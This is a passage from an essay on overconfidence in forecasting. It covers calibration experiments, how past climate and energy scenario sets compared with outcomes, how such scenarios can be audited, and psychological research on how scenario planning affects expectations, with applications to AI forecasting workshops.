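The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern take the conversational account further and argue that the case for human overconfidence is overstated.

1. Asked an uncertain question, people normally offer a guess, which balances the chance of being right against how many possibilities the answer rules out.
2. A narrow range rules out more possibilities than a wide one, so the range question encourages narrow answers.
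3. A one-sided question has no such pull, because "50 million" is as specific a lower bound as "60 million".
4. People whose private probabilities are perfectly calibrated will therefore give ranges that miss too often.

Conclusion: a low hit rate on range questions does not show that people's beliefs are overconfident.

This explains why one-sided questions do better. It also fits the finding that, when asked, people say only about six of their own ten 90% intervals contain the truth. That is hard to reconcile with the usual view, because someone who was really 90% confident in each interval would say nine.

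A preference for informative answers doesn't fully explain the narrow intervals. If it did, removing the reward for narrowness should have raised the hit rate to 80%, but it reached only 57%. McKenzie and colleagues also note that when people estimate their own hit rates, the estimates consistently fall between the stated probability and the true rate, so people are still overconfident, though less than their intervals imply.

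Paying participants under a careless scheme makes it harder to learn what they really believe. If an experimenter rewards them for getting exactly nine out of ten intervals right, their best strategy is to give nine infinitely wide intervals and one absurd one. The interval score avoids this problem because forecasters get the best expected score by stating their honest 10th and 90th percentiles. So the objection applies to many past experiments, but not to every possible one.

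Peter Juslin and colleagues offer an explanation that involves neither vanity nor conversation. They suggest that people answer by recalling a few similar cases and assuming that those cases are typical. Suppose someone thinking about house prices in a city remembers four houses and gives the lowest and highest prices as the range. The price of a fifth house, picked at random, is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the five. It has a two-in-five chance of being the cheapest or the dearest, so the range will contain it only 60% of the time. In general, the hit rate of a range based on n remembered cases is

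(n − 1)/(n + 1)

By this method a 90% interval takes 19 remembered houses, and few people can call 19 relevant cases to mind.

Small samples understate spread, but the proportions in them are correct on average. If 30% of houses cost more than $500,000, then on average 30% of the houses a person remembers will too. Juslin's account therefore predicts that people will do better at judging the probability of a given range than at producing a range themselves, and experiments with preset ranges support this.

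The sampling account explains the finance chiefs' intervals less well. Ben-David and colleagues calculated the volatility implied by each interval, and 58% of the forecasts implied less than the calmest one-year stretch of the previous 60 years. Even a forecaster who remembered only that stretch should have given a wider interval than these. More importantly, a range that is too narrow because it is based on a small sample misses as often as a range of the same width that is too narrow because of overconfidence.

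### What remains when the question improves

*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) gives the best answer to the critics. It reports three preregistered experiments that did not ask people for a range. In the first, 594 people used sliders to show how likely it was that, for example, a randomly chosen Philadelphia worker's commuting time fell in each of several bands. They had to pass a test on how the sliders worked, and they earned more for greater accuracy. The researchers chose the cities at random, which addresses the old suspicion that quizzes contain too many trick questions.

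Participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The experiment also showed where this overconfidence came from. A stranger's commute is uncertain both because commutes vary among workers and because the participant doesn't know exactly how they vary in Philadelphia. The range of probabilities a participant gives should reflect both.

Soll and colleagues measured the spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality. Here it is zero if someone gives every band the same probability and one if they put everything on a single band. The participants averaged 0.435 and the real distributions averaged 0.404, so people had a good sense of how much the world varies. But their knowledge of which bands were most common was so limited that it justified only 0.238, and they had made almost no allowance for that ignorance.

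Telling some participants the median made their answers more accurate but no more concentrated, so their overprecision fell only because their accuracy moved slightly closer to their confidence. In the second experiment, some people got a helpful hint for three questions but not for the next three. Without the hint, their answers became no more cautious than those of people who kept getting hints.

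The third experiment isolated the mistake. Half of its 960 participants estimated what share of cases fell in the most common of five bands. The other half first picked the band they thought was most common, then gave the chance that a random case would fall in it. The second group's estimates should have been lower, since they might have picked the wrong band. The first group's estimates averaged 42%, close to the correct figure of 41%. The second group's averaged 41%, when the correct figure was 28%.

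The less sure those participants were that they had picked the right band, the lower the probability they gave. But the confident ones gave probabilities that were too high, and on average the two effects cancelled out. People seem to think doubt can either raise or lower a probability, when doubt about the choice of band can only lower it.

These experiments show that the range question isn't the whole problem, because people were still overprecise without it. They don't refute Juslin's account, because a person who relies on a few remembered commutes will tend to pick a band that those commutes overrepresent, and then overstate how common it is. They also won't satisfy someone who thinks guessing is a deep habit, since the average bonus for accuracy was less than a dollar. The ten-point error is also smaller than the error the range question usually produces, though the measures aren't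 directly comparable.

The commuting experiments suggest that an analyst may judge quite well how much AI progress would vary around a familiar trend, but then use that variation as the whole range. The range would then leave out the chance that the trend itself is the wrong one.

### What would settle the dispute

A single large experiment could test the rival accounts against each other. The same people would give 80% intervals for many randomly chosen, unrelated quantities, sometimes as ranges and sometimes through one-sided questions, and would be paid substantial sums based on the interval score. One-sided questions and real money should bring the share of intervals that contain the true value close to 80% if Dorst and Mandelkern are right, but leave it well below 80% if beliefs themselves are too narrow.

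A bet would show what people believe more directly. After someone gives an 80% interval, the experimenter lets them choose between winning $100 if the interval contains the true value and winning $100 on a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. Someone who believes their interval has an 80% chance of being right has no reason to prefer either bet, but someone who was only trying to be informative should choose the wheel. To test the sampling account, researchers could show participants a known number of cases and check whether their ranges match the spread of what they saw.

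The choice of benchmark also matters. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) outlines a study planned for 2026 that compares the belief distributions of people and language models with the true distributions, and counts a belief as overprecise if its distribution is narrower than the true one. This test is lenient, since participants in the commuting experiments nearly passed it, with a spread close to the actual one, but were still far too confident.

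Someone running an AI exercise doesn't need to settle much of this debate. If a facilitator asks a panel for a low and a high figure for 2030, the range will probably be too narrow whether the panellists are overconfident, are trying to give a usefully precise answer, or are relying on a few remembered cases. The people who later test a budget against that range will not know which explanation applies. AI workshops also tend to combine three conditions associated with poor hit rates: a range question, a horizon of several years and little feedback.

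For the facilitator, the important part of the dispute is how much of the narrowness a better question would remove. Suppose a panel gives an 80% interval of 10 to 40 gigawatts for a country's AI data centres in 2030, which is a factor of two either side of 20. If the panel's real beliefs are calibrated and only the question was at fault, asking for each end separately will produce a wider range that needs no adjustment. If the beliefs are 1.6 times too narrow, as the one-sided answers in the 2004 experiment suggest, the range on a ratio scale should be about 7 to 61 gigawatts. If they are as narrow as the finance chiefs' were, it should be about 3 to 130 gigawatts, and a grid operator would plan very differently for each of these three ranges.

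Many exercises have panels give "plausible" low and high cases without specifying a probability. People in the quiz studies gave ranges of about the same width whether or not the experimenter asked for 95% certainty, so a panel's plausible range will probably contain the outcome only about half the time. A planner who treats outcomes outside that range as remote would be greatly underestimating their likelihood.

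## How past scenario sets compare with what happened

If panels' "plausible" ranges contain the outcome only about half the time, past scenario sets should have missed often. Many did, but a small set will miss fairly often even when it contains no mistakes. We can't conclude much from the record without first estimating how many misses to expect from sets without mistakes.

### How often a sound set should miss

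Suppose n scenarios and the real outcome are all random draws from the same distribution of possible futures. The formula from the house-price example then applies, so the chance that the set brackets the outcome is (n − 1)/(n + 1). Four scenarios bracket the outcome 60% of the time, five 67% and six 71%. Reaching 90% takes nineteen scenarios, which is too many for most organisations to get a minister to read.

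A scenario usually describes several variables at once, such as growth, employment and energy use. If a set of four scenarios has a 60% chance of bracketing each of five unrelated variables, it has only about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of bracketing all five. Variables that rise and fall together are easier to cover, and if all five moved in perfect step, the chance would be 60%.

Designers usually look for extremes, though, rather than drawing scenarios at random. If a designer correctly places the lowest scenario at the 5th percentile and the highest at the 95th, those two alone will bracket the outcome 90% of the time. With four scenarios, the usual method is a two-by-two grid that combines high and low values of two important uncertainties. If the grid covers 90% of the possibilities on each axis, and the storylines set three other variables effectively at random, the set will bracket all five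 about 17% of the time (0.9² × 0.6³).

Even that assumes the designer knows where the extremes are. A designer who underestimates the spread by half will produce a "90%" range that contains the outcome 59% of the time, no better than the range spanned by four random draws.

### Emissions: a good total from poor parts

Climate research offers the best-documented test, because scientists have relied on published emissions scenarios since 1990 and anyone can compare them with annual statistics. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compares the main scenarios from four generations used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1990 and 2018. It also separates the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation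 and Development (OECD) from the rest of the world.

| Scenario set | Main scenarios | Chance of bracketing, if random | World emissions | OECD countries | Other countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SA90 (1990) | 4 | 60% | Just above the range after 2000 | – | – |
| IS92 (1992) | 6 | 71% | Inside | Inside, near the bottom | Above |
| SRES (2000) | 6 | 71% | Inside | Below | Above |
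| SSP baselines (2017) | 5 | 67% | Inside | Below | Inside, near the top |

Actual world emissions fell within the range of three of the four scenario sets. Random draws would have produced 2.7 such sets on average, so the result is only slightly better than chance. The four results are also not independent, because all the sets were compared with the same run of events.

Emissions growth slightly exceeded the range in the oldest set. Emissions grew by 1.8% a year from 1985 to 2020, compared with 1.7% in the set's highest scenario. The set had one scenario in which things carried on as before and three in which emissions were lower, two of them because of new climate policies. The expected future was therefore also the top of the range, so even slightly faster growth fell outside it. Later sets added high-emission scenarios.

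The newest set's success is weaker evidence than it looks. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) start in 2005, but their developers published the full set in 2017, when nearly all the years used to score them were already over. The scoring was also not fully independent, because two of the paper's authors, Detlef van Vuuren and Rob Swart, had worked on scenario sets that it assesses. However, the emissions data are public and others can repeat the comparison.

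The regional results are much worse. Only two of the six regional comparisons in the table fell inside the range, while random draws would have put about four there. OECD emissions grew more slowly than in any of the main scenarios in SRES, the set built on four storylines, and emissions elsewhere grew faster than in any of them. These two errors nearly cancelled out in the global total.

This was not entirely luck, because international rules count a factory's emissions in the country where it stands, even if it makes goods for export. Moving manufacturing from Europe and North America to China therefore lowered one regional figure and raised the other, with less effect on the total. Pedersen and colleagues could not establish how much of the regional error came from such moves and how much from unexpectedly fast economic growth in poorer countries.

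Totals are easier to bracket than their parts even without any such link. Suppose a total has four equal, unrelated parts, and the range for each part is half as wide as an 80% interval should be, so it contains the true value only 48% of the time. If one scenario takes the low end for all four parts and another takes the high end, the range for the total is four times as wide as the range for one part. But unrelated errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the total is only twice as large, and the range for the total contains the true value 80% of the time. Someone who checks only the total will conclude that the set is well calibrated and miss that the range for every part is too narrow.

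Projections for energy sources show the same weakness. Fossil and non-fossil energy both grew by about 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2017. The 1992 scenarios projected growth of 2.8–4.9% a year for non-fossil energy, so even the lowest projection was too high. The actual rate was at the very bottom of the SRES range. Nuclear power did worse than in most scenarios. The range of the SSP baselines did include the actual growth in non-fossil energy, but the world's population grew faster, and its economy more slowly, than in any of them.

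Part of the problem may come from requiring each storyline to be consistent. In SRES and its successors, a scenario typically describes one kind of world, such as a fast-growing one that burns a lot of coal or a greener one with slower growth in energy use. But the OECD countries came closest to the green storylines, while the rest of the world followed the fast-growing and competitive ones. Writers who require the whole world to follow a single pattern will tend to leave out such mixtures, and adding more scenarios of the same kind won't fix the omission.

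### When to count

How well these sets match what happened also depends on when the comparison is made. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, divide the record into three periods, with emissions growing by 0.6% a year from 1992 to 1998, 2.6% from 1999 to 2012 and 0.8% from 2013 to 2018.

The IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios appeared in 2000, just as emissions began to grow faster. In 2007 Raupach and colleagues warned that emissions were growing faster than in most of its fossil-fuel-heavy scenarios. By 2013 other researchers were asking whether the top of the next set, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), was also too low. Anyone auditing the scenarios in those years would have concluded that they understated the high end. Growth then slowed, and within a few years emissions were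 back near the middle of the ranges.

After that, critics said the high end was too high. They mainly criticized RCP8.5, the highest of the RCPs, in which coal use roughly quintuples by 2100. It lay near the 90th percentile of published scenarios when it came out. Its developers meant it as an unlikely but possible case, but many researchers treated it as business as usual.

Pielke, Burgess and Ritchie (2022), in *Plausible 2005–2050 emissions scenarios project between 2 °C and 3 °C*, compared 1,164 scenarios from the IPCC's fifth assessment and the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways with actual emissions. Only 23% of the scenarios had emissions growth within 0.3 percentage points a year of actual growth from 2005 to 2020. When they extended the comparison to 2050, using the International Energy Agency's projection for future years, 9% were within that margin. All of these scenarios projected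 warming of between 2 °C and 3 °C by 2100, far less than under RCP8.5.

Scenarios that span a wide range have to differ from one another. Most of them will therefore be far from any single outcome, so the 23% shouldn't be read as a hit rate. If all 1,164 had matched the record, they would have had almost no range. The record alone also doesn't rule out the high end, since a few scenarios with more than 3 °C of warming remained when Pielke and colleagues used only the observed years. They ruled those out only by adding the agency's forecast, and they acknowledge that the result depends on that forecast being accurate.

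The same years of emissions data can support opposite conclusions, depending on the measure. The growth rate since 2005 has been towards the low end of the SSP baselines, but the total emitted from 2005 to 2020, about 168 billion tonnes of carbon, was close to RCP8.5, because fast growth early in a period raises emissions in every later year. The total matters more for warming.

The argument now extends to the new generation of scenarios that will feed into the next IPCC reports. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) uses its high scenarios to explore severe risks, bases its medium ones on current policy and aligns its low ones with international agreements. Prater (2026) reports in *Factcheck* that the set no longer includes emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. It also has no scenario that holds warming to 1.5 °C without first overshooting it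 significantly, so the range has narrowed at both ends. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, Pielke (2026) questions whether even the new highest scenario is plausible.

A range for 2100 should narrow as 2100 gets closer, but authors risk centring each new set on the trend of the years just before it. SRES followed a decade of slow emissions growth, which then sped up. The RCPs came out in 2011, late in a decade of fast growth, which then slowed. Two turning points are too few to prove that authors habitually do this, but errors that alternate in direction call for wider ranges. Pedersen and colleagues also recommend keeping the range broad, and they point out that best guesses in this field have not lasted long. In the 1990s the favourite was a medium scenario from the 1992 set, and between 2007 and 2013 it could have been RCP8.5.

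### Energy forecasts that shared a mistake

Forecasts of American energy use were too high for decades. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared dozens of forecasts from the 1970s with actual use in 2000, which was about 103 exajoules, at the very bottom of the forecast range. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was 201 exajoules, nearly double the actual figure. By 1975, one of its authors had cut the forecast to 172 exajoules, which was still 67% too high.

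The outcome was barely inside the range, so an auditor who recorded only hits and misses might count this as a hit. But by the formula for random draws, the outcome should be lowest or second-lowest only 8% of the time with 24 independent forecasts. These forecasts weren't independent. Most forecasters expected energy use to keep growing in step with the economy, as it had for decades, and few foresaw how far high prices and new policies would push Americans to use energy more efficiently. When forecasts share an assumption, 24 of them can provide only as much information as two or three independent ones.

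These forecasts would have been wrong even with accurate inputs. In 1979, Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that were about right, but still overestimated consumption, at 168 exajoules. Other researchers later found that models of this type gave the correct consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones. A scenario set that varied the oil price within such a model would have seemed to cover the uncertainty without addressing the main source of error.

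Some forecasts were accurate only because their errors cancelled out. A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future came close to actual energy use in 1980 because its growth rate was too low for the 1960s and too high for the years after the 1973 oil embargo. By 2000 its medium projection was 37% too high. Hans Landsberg, its lead author, later wrote that "one is a captive of the time of writing".

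The physicist Amory Lovins came closest to actual US energy use in 2000, with a scenario meant to show that the country could choose to use much less energy. The total was almost exactly right, but the mix of sources was badly wrong. Oil and gas supplied 26% of energy in the scenario and 63% in reality, and the scenario included no nuclear power. It also showed energy use falling at the end of the century, when use was actually rising by 1.7% a year.

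In a survey from the early 1980s, nearly 200 energy experts graded the major studies of the previous decade from A to E. Experts who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's study an E for quality, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A−. If the first group had screened a scenario set for plausibility, as analysts did for the UK government's AI scenarios, it would probably have removed the only scenario that got the total right. The second group might have kept that scenario and trusted its forecast for renewables, which was far too high.

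Forecasts can change what people do, so an energy forecast that turned out wrong did not always reflect poor foresight. If people act on a warning, it can look like a bad forecast to someone who checks only the final number. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission predicted slower growth in electricity demand, partly because nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. Its analysis contributed to efficiency standards that lowered demand further, and utilities cancelled orders for power plants.

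The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, has continued to project totals more accurately than their parts. Lopez and colleagues compared its annual outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what happened, and Roger Pielke Jr. reviews their data in *Hits and Misses* (The Honest Broker, 2025). The scenarios based on existing policy tracked total energy demand well. But the 2006–2008 outlooks projected enormous growth in coal-fired electricity, and the agency had cut that projection substantially by 2010.

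Solar power exceeded even the scenarios in which the IEA worked backwards from a climate goal. Those scenarios should have been the optimistic end of the range. Nuclear power fell short of every such scenario from 2010 on. Raising all the clean-energy figures would have made the solar projections more accurate and the nuclear ones less accurate.

According to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, the International Energy Agency's 2025 outlook has the agency's widest range of scenarios yet. Evans and Nam (2025) report in *IEA* that, under governments' stated policies, solar rises by 344% by 2035 and near-term coal use is about 6% higher than in the 2024 outlook. The 2025 outlook also brought back a scenario with no new climate policies, which the agency had dropped in 2020 as implausible. Political support for fossil fuels had grown in the meantime.

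It is less clear whether the ranges for individual technologies are now wide enough. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares probabilistic forecasts of solar and wind costs with the costs in climate-policy scenarios. Many of the scenarios had costs above the forecast median, but most fell inside the forecasts' 50% interval, so the scenarios covered much less uncertainty than the forecasts did. However, when the forecasting method's developers tested it on past data, its solar cost forecasts were too high in every country they examined.

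### How strong is the Shell story?

Advocates of scenario planning most often cite Royal Dutch Shell's scenarios from before the 1973 oil crisis. Three of the six scenarios that Wack's team wrote in 1972 included an oil shortage around 1975. The team also recognised the growing market power of a few producing countries, especially Saudi Arabia. In October 1973, Arab producers cut supplies during a war with Israel, and prices soon rose about fourfold. The team was right about the direction and the underlying cause, but expected the shortage about two years too late.

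The six scenarios did well as a set because they included both shortage and plenty. It is also claimed that they made Shell act differently, but there is little evidence for this. Craig and colleagues say that the exercise made managers alert to surprises and let the company respond more readily to the embargo, but they give no figures for Shell's investment or profits and no comparison with a rival. Wack himself estimated that most of the company's critical decision centres did not act on the scenarios.

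To credit scenarios with Shell's success, we would need to know what its managers would have done without them. Executives at other oil companies could also see that producing countries were gaining power, and some may have prepared without writing scenarios. We would also need to know how many companies wrote scenarios in 1972 that turned out to be useless, since those failures get little attention. Craig and colleagues picked out a success in hindsight when, in 2002, they called a 1990 scenario featuring Middle Eastern terrorism "remarkably prescient". They chose it from several scenarios after the attacks of September 2001.

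The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) includes only one study of company results, which covered two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. Firms that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. The agency counts this as a benefit of using scenarios, but the correlation may instead exist because more profitable firms can better afford a planning department.

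### Hardly anyone checks

The same review, which researchers at the RAND Corporation carried out for the agency, looked for every kind of work that evaluates scenarios and found 52 studies. Many of these classified methods or gave advice on running workshops. The reviewers concluded that there was "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people make about the benefits of scenarios, and that much of the evidence offered came from a few well-known corporate stories. They found no thorough study that went back to organisations that had used scenarios and tested whether their strategies had held up better.

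The search was a quick survey and is now 17 years old. Work such as Pedersen and colleagues' has since filled part of the gap for climate and energy, where annual statistics and quantitative scenarios make checking easy. Even in those fields, checking was once rare. *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* criticizes forecasters for seldom going back over their own work, and cites Landsberg's review of the 1963 study as one of the best exceptions.

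The review also provides evidence on what scenario sets leave out. An American commission on national security examined 20 scenario studies in 1999 and found that they mostly extended current worries into the future. Another comparison found a sharp break with the past in 11 of 22 scenario studies. Ten of those 11 came from an intuitive process, and none of the studies built on formal models contained a surprise. Critics of the two-axis grid say it tends to exclude paradoxical futures because its users discard combinations that look inconsistent. Emissions between 1990 and 2018 reflected such a combination.

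These comparisons don't give an overall hit rate for scenario sets, because researchers have checked only a small and unrepresentative group, mostly long-running public projects and famous successes. Nobody knows whether the many workshop reports with no numbers and no follow-up did better or worse.

### What a fair audit would record

An auditor should set the scoring rules before looking at the results. Only years after publication should count, which would have removed most of the SSPs' score. The auditor should also choose several scoring dates in advance, so that nobody can pick 2007 or 2018 to suit an argument. Scenarios that describe a policy goal should be treated separately, because a government's failure to meet a target does not show that a scenario's writers misjudged the likely range.

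The next step is to list every quantity the scenario set describes and record where the outcome fell relative to each range, including the direction and size of any miss. For American energy use in 2000, where the outcome fell within the range matters more than the fact that it was inside. For SRES, a list with only world emissions would show an outcome within the range but omit the two regions where emissions fell outside their ranges, one above and one below.

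How much the total matters depends on the decision. Carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so climate modellers could still use SRES's world figures. A firm deciding whether to build reactors or solar factories could have relied on the IEA's total for energy demand and lost money on either. Similarly, an AI scenario might get the overall pace of progress right but still mislead a labour ministry about which jobs change first.

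The auditor then needs a benchmark for the score. The (n − 1)/(n + 1) result gives a minimum for scenarios no better than random draws. A tougher benchmark is a range built from the errors in earlier forecasts. This method gave Morgan's student wider ranges for coal than the official scenarios did.

The number of cases also matters. If four scenarios are spread as widely as the real possibilities, they bracket the outcome 60% of the time. If they are centred correctly but spread only half as widely, and both scenarios and outcomes follow a bell curve, they bracket it 37% of the time. An auditor needs about 28 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the narrower sets with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The four generations of emissions scenarios provide far fewer, because they are all scored against one history of world emissions.

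Finally, the auditor should record two things that don't fit into a hit rate. The first is any large event that appeared in no scenario, because a set can score well on every listed variable and still miss an embargo or a pandemic. The second is whether anyone changed course because of a warning. Otherwise California's forecasters would be marked down for a forecast that proved wrong because people acted on it.

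## Whether working through scenarios widens or narrows expectations

The effect of a scenario exercise on participants' expectations needs separate evidence from whether the scenarios covered the actual outcome. Readers may expect only one of the futures described even when the outcome falls within the set's range, and a set that misses the outcome can still get people to consider possibilities they had ignored. Morgan and Keith expected detailed storylines to make people too sure, while Wack and the Oxford group expected them to loosen fixed assumptions. Psychologists have tested several of the mechanisms involved, and a few researchers have tested scenario planning itself.

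### Why a story seems likelier than its ending

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

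Any future that contains both events also contains the suspension, so the pair can't be more probable than the suspension alone. Judging the pair more probable is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman found it in other forecasts too. Students put the chance of a North American flood that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, but the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

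The error depends heavily on a link between the two events. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% of students chose the second. When the question was about one man having a heart attack and a different man being over 55, 29% made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second.

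A detailed AI scenario can be much less likely than the outcome it describes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a large country bans the sale of the most capable AI models by the end of 2028. A scenario writer attributes the ban to AI agents bringing down the national payments system. If that failure has a 5% chance of happening and would lead to a ban 40% of the time, the story has a probability of 2%. The writer then adds a leaked memo showing that the developer knew of the danger. If such a memo would surface in half of these cases, the story's probability falls to 1%.

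Someone who hasn't read the story might put the chance of a ban at 5%, because they can't think of how one would happen. Someone who has read it might give the whole story a 15% chance, because a ban would make sense after a collapse and a scandal. If a ban does happen, it will probably come about in a way the story leaves out.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the Istanbul experiment, rejects the objection that the forecasters misread the question. It argues that nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one version. But because the groups were made up of different people, there is another possible explanation. The mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a real danger, in which case they would also have given a higher estimate for the suspension alone. The other group's lower estimate might then have been the worse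 one. The experiment can't settle this, because nobody knows the right probability.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to assess probabilities. They add that a story made of likely steps tends to seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. If an AI company's security plan needs ten independent safeguards to hold, and each has a 95% chance of holding, the plan has about a 40% chance of failing. Most of that 40% is spread across ten unlikely cases in which a single safeguard fails, and none of them makes a compelling story.

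### What people forget when a list leaves it out

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of a 1978 study, used one for a car that will not start. According to Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, one group of experienced mechanics divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among the tree's seven branches, which included the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". A second group of mechanics got a tree with three of the branches missing.

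The second group should have moved all the breakdowns from the missing branches to "all other problems", but it moved only half of them. People who were not mechanics made a much larger error.

If readers make the same mistake as the mechanics, they will overestimate how much of the future a set of scenarios covers. Suppose four scenarios cover 60% of what could happen. A reader who gives "something else" only half its proper weight will think the four cover 80%.

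Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes left out of a fault tree in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may be unable to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust the tree's author to have listed everything important. The first two explanations held up. In an AI workshop, this means that a "none of these" box on the form will not help much by itself, because participants have to think of what might go in it.

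### Parts weigh more than the whole

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was split into two. *Support Theory (1994)*, by Tversky and Koehler, turned this into a general account of probability judgement. In one of their experiments, as retold in *Support Theory* on the marketing site Stacked Marketer, people put the probability of a death being from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart attacks, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

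The theory treats a judged probability as a share of the evidence that comes to mind:

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s is the "support" for a description, or how strong the evidence for it seems. Describing an event A in parts usually raises s(A), even though the event is the same.

Suppose a panel is judging whether AI progress will slow sharply before 2030. If the support is 1 for a slowdown and 3 for no slowdown, the panel will put the probability of a slowdown at 25%. A facilitator who lists causes of a slowdown, such as power shortages, a war over Taiwan and a loss of investors, might raise the support for a slowdown to 2 and the panel's estimate to 40%. If the facilitator instead lists ways progress could continue, and raises the support for no slowdown from 3 to 5, the estimate will fall to 17%.

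Unpacking can therefore widen a range or narrow it, depending on which possibilities the facilitator unpacks.

Even when unpacking widens a range, it can leave people with inconsistent beliefs. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios about political futures. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that some then gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than one. Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls "foxes", were more prone to this than experts committed to one big idea, because the foxes found too many of the scenarios plausible.

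Inconsistent probabilities may still be an improvement for someone who started out too sure. A forecaster might give slow, normal and fast progress probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, then change these to 25%, 80% and 25% after a day of scenarios about the extremes. The new probabilities total 130%. Scaled back to 100%, they become about 19%, 62% and 19%, a wider spread than before. Whether this spread is more accurate depends on how likely the extremes really are.

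### Tests of scenario planning itself

In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) reported that business students gave wider 90% intervals after working through scenarios than before. The students chose a strategic issue and gave intervals for quantities such as profit margin or market share. Schoemaker suggests that the conjunction fallacy, which makes detailed stories about unusual futures seem more likely, offset the overconfidence that leads people to neglect such futures.

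However, there was no control group. Students who are asked for their ranges again right after a session on how uncertain the future is can easily guess which way their answers are supposed to move.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 people read one scenario, two conflicting scenarios or, as a control, none. Each person then forecast a quantity, such as Chicago's murder rate or the world's population, over the next fifty years. People who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than people who read none, and adding a second scenario did not bring confidence back down.

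Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished confidence, the belief that a particular forecast is right, from uncertainty, the range of values someone thinks possible. They found that the number and type of scenarios affected uncertainty. Confidence and uncertainty can rise together. After a workshop, someone may trust their best guess about data centre demand more because they have better reasons for it, while also allowing for a much higher figure than before.

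*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* found that people who based a forecast on one scenario made more extreme forecasts in that scenario's direction, and were more confident in them, if they had also seen a second scenario with the opposite outlook. A facilitator who showed people both scenarios, then took the top of a range from forecasts based on the optimistic one and the bottom from forecasts based on the pessimistic one, would therefore get a wider range than if each person had seen only one scenario, and the forecasters would be more confident in each end.

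When people have to combine scenarios with data, the results look worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students charts of past weekly demand for six phones and tablets. Some students also got a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language. In a typical worst case, a dispute with a supplier threatened production. All the students forecast demand for the next week and said how likely it was to fall within 5% of their forecast.

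The researchers had generated the charts, so they knew that demand varied randomly around 125 units, with a standard deviation of 12.5 for three products and 25 for the other three. They then calculated the standard deviation implied by each student's confidence. It was about 5 units for the steadier products and 5 to 6 for the more erratic ones, and the scenarios made no significant difference. Only 6 of the 408 answers implied too much variation.

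The scenarios made the forecasts less accurate. The average error was about 17 units without them and 23–24 with them, compared with 11 for ordinary forecasting software. The students gave too much weight to the latest week's demand, which should have had almost no influence because the variation was random. For the steadier products, when the latest figure was 10 units above the average, forecasts rose by about 11 units in the group without scenarios and by about 15 in the groups with them. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that the students paid attention to whichever scenario agreed with the latest figure and discounted the other.

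People in an AI workshop could easily do the same. After a year of rapid progress, they may read the slow scenario, agree that it belongs in the set, and give it no weight. More dramatic wording may not help, since strong language affected the students' forecasts no more than mild language did. A feedback form wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the students who received scenarios rated them about 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

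### What experts did in three workshops

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, came much closer to real practice than giving students a paragraph about mobile phones. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding on roads, rail lines and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included company heads, transport executives and government planners, and their views fed into the agencies' plans.

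Each expert first said which investments the agency should make, and how sure they were. They then read one scenario, spent the morning discussing it with others who had read the same one, and judged the investments again. In the afternoon they heard from the groups that had worked on the other scenarios, and judged the investments a third time.

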